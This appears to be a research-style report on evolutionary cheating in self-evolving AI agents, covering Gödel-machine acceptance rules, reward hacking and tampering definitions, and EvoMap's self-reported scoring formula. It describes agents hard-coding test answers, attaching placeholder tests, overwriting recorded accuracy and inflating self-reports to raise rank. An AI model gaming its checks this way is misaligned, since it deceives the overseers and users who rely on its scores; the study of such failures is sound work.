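# Evolutionary cheating in self-evolving agent networks

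## How self-evolving agents are scored and selected

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent that changes its own code, memory, tools or weights and keeps the changes that score well. Researchers build such agents because improving software by hand is slow and expensive, and a program that can write code can in principle do some of that work on itself. The process resembles biological evolution fairly closely. The program makes altered copies of itself, and the copies with the best scores tend to become the parents of later copies. Evolutionary cheating occurs when a copy survives because it raises its score without doing what its developers wanted.

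The field is young. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement. Of these, 74% appeared in 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

### Agents, harnesses and lineages

Chen and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system that is built around a large language model and works in a loop. The system checks the current state (files, tool output), takes an action such as running a command, checks what changed, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent in this sense.

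The harness is the code that runs the model, gives it tools and memory, and often scores it. It also includes the prompts and stopping rules. Because the harness is ordinary text and code, an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness. Most of the systems below improve this way, while their language model stays the same.

A variant is one version of an agent, or of a piece of its work, that competes for a place in the next round. Its lineage is the chain of earlier variants it descends from.

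### One turn of the loop

Suppose a coding agent's job is to repair bugs, and its harness contains a crude routine for doing so. The routine opens the faulty file, rewrites the entire file to include a correction, and stops.

In each turn of the loop, the agent proposes a change to itself. Suppose it reads the logs of its latest repairs and finds that many failed because rewriting a whole file damaged lines that had worked before. It copies its own code and changes the repair routine in the copy to replace only the faulty lines. The harness runs this new variant on, say, fifty bugs and tests each repair. The variant's score is the number of bugs for which every test passes. Under the simplest rule, the harness keeps the version with the higher score, so if the old version repaired 24 bugs and the new one repairs 27, it keeps the new one. The next turn starts from that version. The loop differs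 from ordinary trial and error because the agent uses its new bug-fixing routine to write its next change to itself.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides this loop among a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that writes candidate changes, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The same agent can be both solver and proposer, but the gate is usually a separate piece of code.

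The bug-fixing agent is invented, but it resembles a real one. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, improves an agent that does machine-learning research and has its own routine for repairing programs that crash. In the run described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent did not edit itself. A separate agent, which Weco's engineers had developed by hand, wrote the rewrites. Over eight days the loop produced 99 proposed rewrites, kept the seven that beat the best version so far, and discarded the rest. The grade of the best version rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

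### What a network adds

In an agent network, many agents publish, rank and reuse one another's work. An agent with a better bug-fixing routine uploads it to a shared registry, which ranks it, and another agent that runs into the same kind of error downloads it instead of writing its own. This saves each agent from having to solve the same problem, such as a timeout error, separately. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures EvoMap, a network that works roughly this way.

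Within one agent, the score determines what the next turn starts from, but in a network it also determines what strangers find when they search, and they may know very little about how the work was produced. Lineages also cross between owners, so a routine on one person's machine can descend from the work of agents that person has never heard of.

### Goals and quality signals

The goal is what the designers or users want the work to achieve. The quality signal is the number or verdict a system uses to rank, keep or pay for the work. The scoring rule is the procedure that turns evidence about the work into that signal. For the bug-fixing agent, the goal is software that works for its users, and the signal is 27 out of 50.

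An agent can score well without achieving the goal that the score is meant to measure, even if nobody intends this. If the tests for a bug try only three inputs, then a repair that handles only those three counts as a complete success. The goal affects the loop only through the choice of tests. Evolutionary computing has long faced the same problem with fitness functions, where a bad choice of function can lead the search to a solution that nobody wanted. Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment.

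Systems draw on very different signals, and it matters who produces each one and who could check it.

| Quality signal | In the bug-fixing example | Who produces it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent states that its routine repairs 95% of bugs | The agent that did the work | Anyone who reruns the work, but nobody has |
| Tests the agent writes | The agent adds its own test to the repair, and the test passes | The agent that did the work | Anyone who reads the test and tries it on code that still has the bug |
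| Visible tests | The agent can read the tests, or its results on them, while it works | The designers write the tests and the harness runs them | The designers, by comparing the results with those on tests the agent has not seen |
| Hidden tests | The harness scores the repair on tests whose content and results the agent cannot see | The designers or an outside evaluator | Whoever holds the tests, or an auditor they let in |
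| Peer votes | Other agents rate the routine | Other agents or their users | The network's operator, by comparing votes with reruns |
| Usage counts | 400 agents have downloaded the routine | The network's server logs | The operator, though a download does not show that the routine worked |
| A language model as judge | A model reads the repair and gives it a mark out of ten | The model, under a prompt that the operator wrote | People, or another model, by marking a sample again |
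| Formal proof | A proof that the new routine is better under a stated definition of "better" | A proof-search program or a mathematician | Anyone with a proof checker, though the checker cannot tell whether the definition fits the goal |

Chen and colleagues rank such signals by reliability, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They report that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is more reliable. Training a model on its own output works where a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where it cannot. However, even a reliable signal can measure something other than the intended goal.

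Many systems combine scoring signals. In AIDE², the agent uses a public score to guide its work on a task, and the gate then uses a private grade from data the agent never sees. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent provides an extra signal on each coding task before the full benchmark run.

### Accepting a change only with a proof

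*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a very strict standard for accepting changes long before language-model agents existed. It describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed self-referential formal statements in 1931.

The machine starts with an ordinary and possibly rather poor problem solver, and runs a proof searcher beside it. Its initial code also contains axioms. These describe the hardware, the starting program itself and whatever the designers know about the environment, and they include a utility function, u. In the typical version u is the total reward that the machine can expect to collect from the present moment until the end of its lifetime. The searcher goes through candidate rewrites, each together with an attempted proof, until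 it has proved a statement of this form:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the present code)

Schmidhuber's machine switches to new code once it has proved that switching now is worth more, under its utility function u, than continuing to run its present code. Running the present code includes continuing the search, so its value already counts any better rewrite the search might find later. If switching now is still worth more, the machine has nothing to gain by waiting. Schmidhuber concludes from this that each accepted change is globally optimal, not merely a small improvement, relative to the given u and provided that the axioms are consistent. The same proof covers later rewrites, since their effects are also part of u. He also considers whether the machine could replace u with a "bogus" function that promises enormous rewards. He answers that it could not, because it would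 first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to its current u.

The drawback is that the machine cannot adopt a real improvement if no proof of it exists, or if it cannot find one within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber had earlier used a looser rule. His success-story algorithm let a program modify itself, then undid the modifications that had not, on the evidence so far, led to faster reward.

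### Accepting a change on benchmark results

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the goal of self-improvement but drops the requirement to prove that each change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems without restrictive assumptions. For example, whether an extra testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that formal reasoning can handle chance, and that the hard part is adequately modeling a complex learning system and then deriving a proof from the model.

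Zhang and colleagues judge each change by results on coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with tests attached. Their system starts from a single coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents and is more likely to pick agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads its own benchmark logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which yields a new agent. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of tasks from Python repositories, the new agent first gets 10 tasks to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. An agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whether or not it beat its parent.

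After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the changes look much like the invented example above. The system rewrote its editing tool so that it could replace a particular string instead of the whole file, and it added a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has another model choose the best one.

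### What was gained and what was given up

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main advantage is that it actually runs. It can try any change that an agent can write down, including changes nobody could prove anything about. Low-scoring agents stay in the archive, so a lineage can also recover from a drop in score. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two ancestors that scored below their parents.

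There is decent evidence that the higher scores reflect real skill and not just a good fit to one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues moved the best SWE-bench agent to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with that model. On Polyglot, which was not used to select it, the agent reached 28.9%. Both benchmarks consist of coding tasks with tests, though, so these results only show transfer between similar tasks. Later systems reportedly score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, but it used another language model, so the difference cannot be attributed to the loop alone.

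A higher score doesn't guarantee that a change made the agent better. The agent that went from 24 repairs to 27 may have improved only by luck. If two equally good variants each repaired about half of fifty bugs on average, independently of each other, the newer one would come out ahead by three or more about 30% of the time. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of selection on three benchmarks with two language models. When the gate accepted any update with a higher score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates were no better than the version they replaced. They attribute this to small samples and repeated use of the same validation tasks. Their own gate, which requires statistical evidence before it accepts a change, reduced the figure to 2.78%. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less exposed to this problem than the simple gate because a lucky newcomer joins its parent in the archive instead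 of replacing it, but luck still affects which agents produce offspring.

Wu and colleagues propose a standard of evidence between proof and raw score. The designer sets an acceptable risk of ever adopting a useless or harmful change over the entire run, and the system accepts a change only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk below that level. The guarantee depends on fresh, valid test data. In one of their simulations, a rule that adopted changes after only eight paired trials accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. They acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than the kind of proof a Gödel machine requires, since it covers one declared test objective and leaves out the full comparison of possible futures.

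Comparing benchmark scores also loses much of what the proof provided, because a benchmark measures how well an agent does now, whereas the proof covered everything the agent would later become. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. This is plausible, but in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) identified a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. They therefore estimate that potential from the combined results of the agent's descendants.

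Without a proof requirement, the scoring rule needs another safeguard. Schmidhuber's machine could leave all of its software open to rewriting because any change to u had to pass the test of the old u. Designers who rely on benchmarks must instead keep part of the system out of the agent's reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive and the choice of parents are fixed, and *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the mechanism that generates its self-improvement instructions is also fixed and handcrafted. Wu and colleagues require that no candidate change can rewrite or bypass the evaluator. This separation can fail, and some Darwin Gödel Machine runs produced tampering.

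Even with proof, the signal can differ from the goal, because a Gödel machine proves that a rewrite is useful according to u, and people write u. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the most rewarding behavior is to repeat the same pleasurable action as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, with a valid proof that this is the right decision. Zhang and colleagues similarly worry that if benchmarks leave out something people care about, such as safety, each generation of self-modification could take agents further from what people intended.

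## What counts as evolutionary cheating

Ye and colleagues use the phrase "evolutionary cheating" once in their study of EvoMap, in a passage on earlier research into agent security. They apply it to two practices. Agents attach placeholder tests that pass no matter what the accompanying work does, and they can inflate the facts they report about their own work, which raises its rank. Ye and colleagues don't define the phrase formally, so it is unclear whether an agent has to know that its test is empty, or whether a useless routine counts if nobody downloads it.

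### A definition with three conditions

A piece of work is an evolutionary cheat if it meets three conditions:

1. Something about the work earns it a higher quality signal than the version it competes with, and would tend to do so again if the system repeated the scoring.
2. The work serves the goal no better than that other version does.
3. Because of the higher signal, some process carries the work forward. For example, a harness keeps it as a parent, a registry ranks it where other agents find and copy it, or a payment funds more work of the same kind.

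In symbols, let S(v) be the signal that version v can expect and G(v) how well v serves the goal. If b is the version it competes with, usually its parent or a rival, then the first two conditions are:

S(v) > S(b) and G(v) ≤ G(b)

The third condition is that the system retains v because S(v) is higher.

Suppose a variant of the bug-fixing agent starts reading the tests and writing repairs that return the expected answers for only the tested inputs. Its score rises from 24 bugs to 40, so the harness keeps it, but the software still fails on every other input and its users gain nothing. If the harness had discarded the variant, the agent would still have gamed the tests, but the cheating would not have evolved.

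One variant can contain both a real improvement and a cheat, such as more careful file repair and a few hard-coded answers. It therefore makes more sense to apply the definition to each edit, by comparing the variant with and without that edit. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) faced the same problem in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, because a single round of changes to a harness can hide two bad lines among many harmless ones. They therefore tested whether auditors could find the responsible lines as well as spot a bad change.

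The second condition is the hardest to apply because someone has to say what the goal was, and people often work this out only after they see a solution they dislike. In one case from evolutionary computing, a program designed a lens system that met every formal specification and beat two earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. Nobody had thought to rule that out, though it's fairly clear that the designers wanted a lens somebody could build. When designers and users want different things, work that serves one group's goal well can be cheating relative to the other's.

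### Early cases, and why intent is not a condition

This report takes its idea of evolutionary cheating from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures by copying, varying and selecting them. Many of the anecdotes predate language-model agents by decades. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move across simulated land, and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that reached high speeds by falling over. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero and scored the landing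 as very gentle.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, is closer to today's coding agents. The more tests a candidate repair passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. Researchers ran it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

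Charles Ofria's experiment looks the most like deliberate deception. He wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they encountered them. He then randomized the inputs. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some organisms passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

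These organisms didn't mean to fool Ofria. Mutants that happened to stop in the test survived, and mutants that didn't stop were deleted. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution lacks foresight and intention. The main reason to leave intent out of the definition is that selection on a bad signal has the same effect whether or not anything in the system understands the signal. The other reason is that an investigator can compare code, tests and scores, but usually can't establish what an agent or its owner had in mind. In their audit, Wang and colleagues similarly classify an edit by the observable difference between the harness before and after it, without reference to the model's intent. Ye and colleagues write that agents "learn to bypass" EvoMap's test requirement, but they don't distinguish tests that an agent composed from tests that client software or a human supplied.

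Intent still matters when deciding how to respond to cheating. An operator who lies may deserve a ban, but if a blind search exploits a loophole, the scoring rule should be improved.

The anecdotes can't show how common cheating is, because Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they picked them from 90 submissions. They do think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. Some of their other anecdotes describe solutions that went beyond what the researchers had thought possible. An unexpected solution isn't cheating if it serves the goal.

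### Three routes to a cheat

An agent can arrive at the same hard-coded repair in different ways, and each leaves different evidence behind.

The agent can find the repair by search within one run, trying one patch after another until the tests pass. The patch that passes happens to return canned answers. The run doesn't change the agent's code or weights, and the patch meets the third condition only if somebody merges it, saves it or publishes it for others. An investigator can find the evidence in the run's log, which shows the failed attempts.

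Selection among variants can produce cheating without any single agent discovering how to cheat. Suppose one variant has a slightly different repair routine that tends to produce canned answers. The harness gives it a higher score, and its descendants inherit the routine. Each log may look normal on its own, so the investigator has to compare parents with offspring. GenProg and Ofria's organisms are both examples of this kind of cheating.

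Learning changes the agent itself. Training on the test score can adjust a model's weights so that it is more likely to give canned answers in all its future work. A memory file can have a similar effect if the agent records that a certain kind of patch passes and reads the note before its next task. The habit then survives even if somebody deletes every patch it produced.

These routes can also combine. In another experiment from the collection, researchers evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks evolved to ignore the objects and learn only to expect the opposite of their most recent reward. Selection had favored a way of learning that was itself a cheat, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order.

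### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score by a route that does not achieve the goal. It roughly covers the first two conditions and says nothing about the third. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function gives points for the results. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

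J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy that designers measure and J₂ is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

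They prove that safe proxies are very rare when the set of policies is broad. If the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. If the set is finite and its policies differ in what they do, every true reward function has at least one proxy that is informative, not equivalent to it, and still unhackable. An archive of a few hundred agents is a finite set, but the theorem only establishes that such a proxy exists, and designers have to choose their scoring rule before they know which variants the agents will write.

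Evolutionary cheating differs from this formal notion in two ways. First, hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, and it means that a bad trade is available somewhere in the set. Skalse and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that hacking will occur. Evolutionary cheating has occurred only when a particular piece of work has gained from the gap and survived. Second, the formal definition requires the true reward to fall. Attaching a placeholder test to a mediocre routine makes the routine no worse, so the change is not a hack in the formal sense, but it is a cheat under the three conditions if it moves the routine ahead of an equally good or better one.

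*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers another definition, which compares policies with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a driving example. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, since one reversed pair of policies is no longer enough to make a proxy hackable. The definition suits self-evolving agents well because the parent is a natural base. However, it would miss a lineage whose score climbs for fifty generations while its real ability stays the same, which is one of the main cases the term evolutionary cheating should cover.

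### Tampering, overfitting, misevolution and fraud

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent may alter the reward function or the information that the function receives. The term excludes gaming, in which the agent leaves the process intact and exploits what it rewards. The empty list was gaming in this sense. In another GenProg experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched target files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs.

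The deletion was clearly tampering, but it's a weak example of evolutionary cheating because the program responsible gained no advantage over the peers that shared its perfect score. Wang and colleagues describe an edit in which two lines of code replace a variant's accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it. This edit meets both definitions if the harness selects variants by their recorded scores.

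Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between tampering and other reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the distinction somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering too. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also lists tampering as one of six categories of reward hacking. The distinction is still useful in practice because putting the scorer out of the agent's reach can block some tampering but does not fix a flawed test, such as one that accepts an empty list.

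Overfitting means fitting the particular examples used for scoring instead of the wider task. The networks that relied on alternating food and poison overfitted, and they were also evolutionary cheats. But a model can overfit without leaving any descendants. An overfitted variant may also be better than its parent at the real task, though by less than its score suggests. Such a variant fails the second condition, although any edits that fit only the test set may still meet it.

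"Misevolution" is a broader term than evolutionary cheating because it doesn't require a score to rise. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines it as self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes, and studies it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. An agent that becomes less careful about safety as its memory fills up has misevolved even if nobody ranks it. A tool that works well but has a security hole is also a case of misevolution, but it's an evolutionary cheat only if users' goals include security and the tool scored higher because of the hole or the neglect behind it.

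Fraud depends on what a person knew. An operator who sells a routine knowing it doesn't work commits fraud, even if the buyer deletes it and nothing descends from it. The routine also becomes an evolutionary cheat if a registry ranks it highly because of false claims and other agents build on it.

### How biologists define a cheat

Biologists have also argued about the word. Ghoul, Griffin and West (2013), in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, report the complaint that "cheating" misleadingly implies cognitive intent. They keep the term and define it formally, and Leeks, West and Ghoul (2021) restate their definition in *The evolution of cheating in viruses*. A trait is cheating if it raises the cheat's inclusive fitness and lowers a cooperator's, and if both effects occur because the cheat, instead of another cooperator, receives the benefit of cooperation. Inclusive fitness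 counts the genes an individual passes on both directly and through relatives.

Some bacteria release molecules that collect scarce iron, which all nearby cells can use. A cell that makes none of these molecules still gets iron and saves the resources needed to make them. Leeks and colleagues describe such cases as a game in which each of N members can contribute to a shared pot, which is multiplied by M and split equally. A contributor gets back M/N per unit, so with ten members and a multiplier of three, it gets back only 0.3 for each unit it contributes. Selection then favors contributing nothing, and no cell has to make a decision.

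The biological definition of cheating requires a cooperator who loses out, while evolutionary cheating requires a goal that the work fails to serve. GenProg's empty list exploited no cooperator, so a biologist wouldn't call it cheating. Agent networks fit the biological definition better. Publishers who test their work properly make a ranking worth trusting, and a publisher with a placeholder test benefits from that trust without testing its own work properly. Whether the honest publishers lose anything is a separate question.

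Biologists' tests for cheating are worth adapting to agents. To show that one strain cheats another, Leeks and colleagues would grow the two separately and together. The cheat should do worse than the cooperator when each grows alone but better when they are mixed, and the cooperator should do worse in the mixture than alone. A rough equivalent for agents is to compare two variants under the system's ordinary scoring rule and then under a careful check of how well each meets the goal. A cheat scores higher than the other variant under the ordinary rule but no higher under the careful check.

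Poor work is not automatically cheating. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), a review of partnerships between species, argues for defining cheating by relative fitness, so cheats must be able to spread. It found many observations of low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that any were cheats. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* likewise distinguishes cheats from bacteria that only contribute less and from those that only gain from mixing with others. Cheats contribute less and gain enough from this to outcompete the cooperator. The third condition makes the same distinction for agents. Agents never reuse most of the work on EvoMap, so finding a placeholder test there is not enough to show that a cheat has spread.

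Biologists also disagree about whether a cheat must descend from cooperators. Requiring this would exclude cuckoos that lay their eggs in the nests of other species, and virus-like particles that people manufacture to interfere with an infection. Leeks and colleagues prefer the broader definition, without this requirement, because it groups things that have the same effect on fitness. The broader definition also suits agent networks, where it's often impossible to tell whether a person wrote a placeholder test or an agent arrived at one. Under this definition, work can be an evolutionary cheat because of how it survives, even if a person designed it from scratch.

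### Hard cases

A routine published without a test is unverified, but publishing it is not yet cheating, because the routine may work and a missing test doesn't by itself raise a score. It becomes cheating if the publisher also reports a long run of successful checks, the report lifts a useless routine above better ones, and others then build on the routine. Ye and colleagues count missing tests together with placeholder tests when they conclude that most work on EvoMap bypasses validation. Their count is a fair measure of how little anyone has checked, but it would overstate the amount of cheating.

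Client software can produce placeholder tests without any agent's involvement. For example, the program connecting agents to a network might attach the same test command to everything they publish, and that command might only print a version number. Every routine would pass, so the test would give none of them an advantage over the others. But it would let through useless routines that it should have stopped, and any of these that then rank well and spread are cheats. The client's developers are responsible for the test, even though the cheats are published under other people's names.

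In a post that Ye and colleagues paraphrase, an EvoMap user describes farming points with two AIs, one to claim tasks and generate work and another to review and publish it. This credit farming is legitimate, if unattractive, as long as the work is useful. If the work isn't useful, the scheme can meet all three conditions even when no other agent copies it, because publishing on EvoMap costs credits, and the credits from one batch can pay for the next.

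Under the definition, a routine can be a cheat even if the agent offering it is honest. EvoMap's ranking includes the agent's own estimate of how likely its work is to succeed. If an agent sincerely reports 99% for a routine that usually fails, and that estimate lifts the routine above a better one, the routine is a cheat once other agents adopt it. Over many rounds, such a ranking rule favors overconfident agents over well-calibrated ones.

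If 100 variants serve the goal equally well, one still has to score highest, and the harness keeps it. If that winner was just lucky in its runs, it is not a cheat, because scoring all the variants again would probably produce a different winner. This is why the first condition requires an advantage that would tend to recur. The case is less clear if the harness always uses the same fifty bugs and the winner happens to suit them, because its advantage would recur every time but vanish on fresh bugs. This is overfitting, and it counts as evolutionary cheating once the harness keeps the variant because of it.

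The most awkward case is a faulty test that only a wrong program can pass. Suppose a test for a calendar routine treats 2100 as a leap year, which it is not. A program that passes must give its users a wrong date, and if the harness keeps it over a correct one, the program meets all three conditions, even though it did exactly what the test required and had no honest way to pass. "Cheat" is a harsh word for such a program, but an exception would make the definition depend on blame again, and the program's descendants would inherit the wrong calendar either way. The designers have to correct the test, since a more honest agent would only fail it.

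## A network that scores agents on what they report about themselves

On the EvoMap network, a score determines which uploads other agents can see, and much of that score comes from information the uploading agent reports about its own work. In the first large study of the network, Ye and colleagues showed that a publisher can raise the score by changing this information without changing the work. It is much less clear how often agents or their owners do this.

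### From a local fix to a shared asset

Each agent runs a program called Evolver on its owner's machine, and a central server, the Hub, stores what the agents publish. An agent with a new task searches its own store first, then the Hub, and writes a new solution only if it finds no match. It publishes the solution only if someone has turned on sharing.

A published solution has up to three parts:

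- A Gene is a general strategy for one class of problem. It contains the conditions for using the strategy, limits on what the agent may change, and validation commands that must succeed afterwards. A Gene for timeout errors might tell the agent to inspect certain calls in the code, forbid it to touch the project's version history, and require the project's tests to pass.
- A Capsule is a specific solution that follows a Gene, such as a patch that replaces one slow call. It also contains the error message that tells other agents when to reuse it, and some figures about how well it has worked.
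- An EvolutionEvent is a record of how the Capsule came about. It lists the size of the change and the Genes that guided it, so that an auditor can trace the lineage.

Evolver runs the Gene's validation commands after each change. It saves the Capsule if they all pass and undoes the change if any fail. The whole check runs on the publisher's machine, using commands that came with the Gene, and the Hub receives only a report of the result. Publishers can also skip Evolver and upload directly to the Hub. In the sample upload in EvoMap's *AI Agent Integration Guide*, the publisher fills in a confidence of 0.85, a change of one file and ten lines, and an outcome of "success".

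### How the Hub scores an upload

New uploads start as hidden candidates. The Hub turns away close copies of existing work and gives the rest a score out of 100 called the GDI, which Ye and colleagues expand as Genetic Desirability Index. At a GDI of 25 or more, the Hub promotes the upload, and other agents can then find it. The Hub recalculates the score every hour from four components:

GDI = 0.35 × Intrinsic + 0.30 × Usage + 0.20 × Social + 0.15 × Freshness

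Usage reflects how often other agents download the work and apply it successfully. Social reflects their votes and reviews, and Freshness falls while nobody uses the work. A new upload has no users or votes yet, so the component that can distinguish it from other new uploads is mostly Intrinsic, which the Hub fixes at publication. According to the official formula, Intrinsic is the average of six numbers between 0 and 1:

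Intrinsic = ⅙ × [C + min(S/10, 1) + max(0, 1 − F×L/1000) + min(T/5, 1) + min(ℓ/200, 1) + R/100]

| Symbol | Meaning | Full marks for |
|---|---|---|
| C | The agent's confidence that the Capsule works | 1 |
| S | Success streak: how many times in a row the Capsule has passed validation | 10 or more |
| F × L | Files changed times lines changed | As close to 0 as possible |
| T | Number of specific triggers, such as exact error messages | 5 or more |
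| ℓ | Length of the summary in characters | 200 or more |
| R | The publisher's reputation; new agents start at 50 | 100 |

Ye and colleagues classify the first five as self-reports. The Hub could count the characters in a summary itself, which would make that number accurate, but a publisher can still write a longer summary without improving anything. The other four also have sensible purposes. Rewarding small edits, for example, encourages agents to change only what they need to. But the Hub doesn't receive the full history of the edit, so it can't tell whether an agent that reports five changed lines really changed five hundred.

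The formula has no term for the quality of the tests or for whether any exist. Tests affect the score only through the success streak, and a vacuous (placeholder) test never breaks a streak. EvoMap describes the Intrinsic component on its website as "code analysis, test coverage", but none of the six terms measures either.

Reputation is meant to be the independent term. Ye and colleagues describe it as the success rate when other agents run the publisher's work. EvoMap's *Reputation System*, an undated page of its documentation, gives a different rule. A publisher starts at 50 and gains up to 25 points for the share of its settled uploads that the Hub promoted, up to 13 for its average GDI, and up to 12 for work that others have used. A publisher with 30 uploads, all promoted with an average GDI of 40 and none ever used, would have a reputation of 50 + 25 + 5.2 = 80.2. According to the same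 page, the Hub accepts self-reported values at full weight from a reputation of 70 upwards. An agent's earlier self-reports could therefore earn full weight for its later ones, even if no other agent had used its work. Nobody seems to have tested this on the live network.

The score also affects how many credits an agent earns. Ye and colleagues list 200 credits for registering, 20 for each promotion, 10 to 30 for reporting the results of a validation, and up to 12 each time another agent calls the work, depending on the work's GDI. Users can also post bounties, which are tasks with a reward.

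### The crawl and its 95 EvolutionEvents

Ye and colleagues collected data from the network's public interface from 11 February to 30 March 2026. They found 128,054 agents, 799,389 Genes, 792,481 Capsules, 95 EvolutionEvents, and 92,414 bounties with 123,246 submissions. They count Genes and Capsules separately to reach over 1.5 million "assets", but agents upload a Gene and a Capsule together, so the number of separate solutions is probably closer to 800,000.

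EvolutionEvents are supposed to be the audit trail, but there are only 95 of them, about one for every 8,300 Capsules. Ye and colleagues don't explain the low count, which is hard to account for because publishers have a reason to include events. EvoMap tells them that an event is optional but "strongly recommended" because it raises the GDI. The crawl also stored a field for events attached to other assets, so the Hub may keep most events inside those records, and the count of 95 may cover only the ones it lists separately. Or the events may stay on the publishers' machines. The low count alone doesn't show that agents are hiding their history.

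Ye and colleagues also recorded each asset's lineage and number of forks (copies that another agent then modifies). But their results cover scores, downloads and rewards, not how often one Capsule descended from another, so their study provides little evidence about evolution in the sense of descent with modification.

### Hardly anyone uses or rates the work

Agents had never called 98% of the assets, meaning no agent had selected and downloaded them. Ye and colleagues report that agents reused, or managed to apply, 97% of the Capsules they called. Almost all calls went to Capsules. If almost all the called assets were Capsules too, agents could have called about 4% of Capsules, which is still very few.

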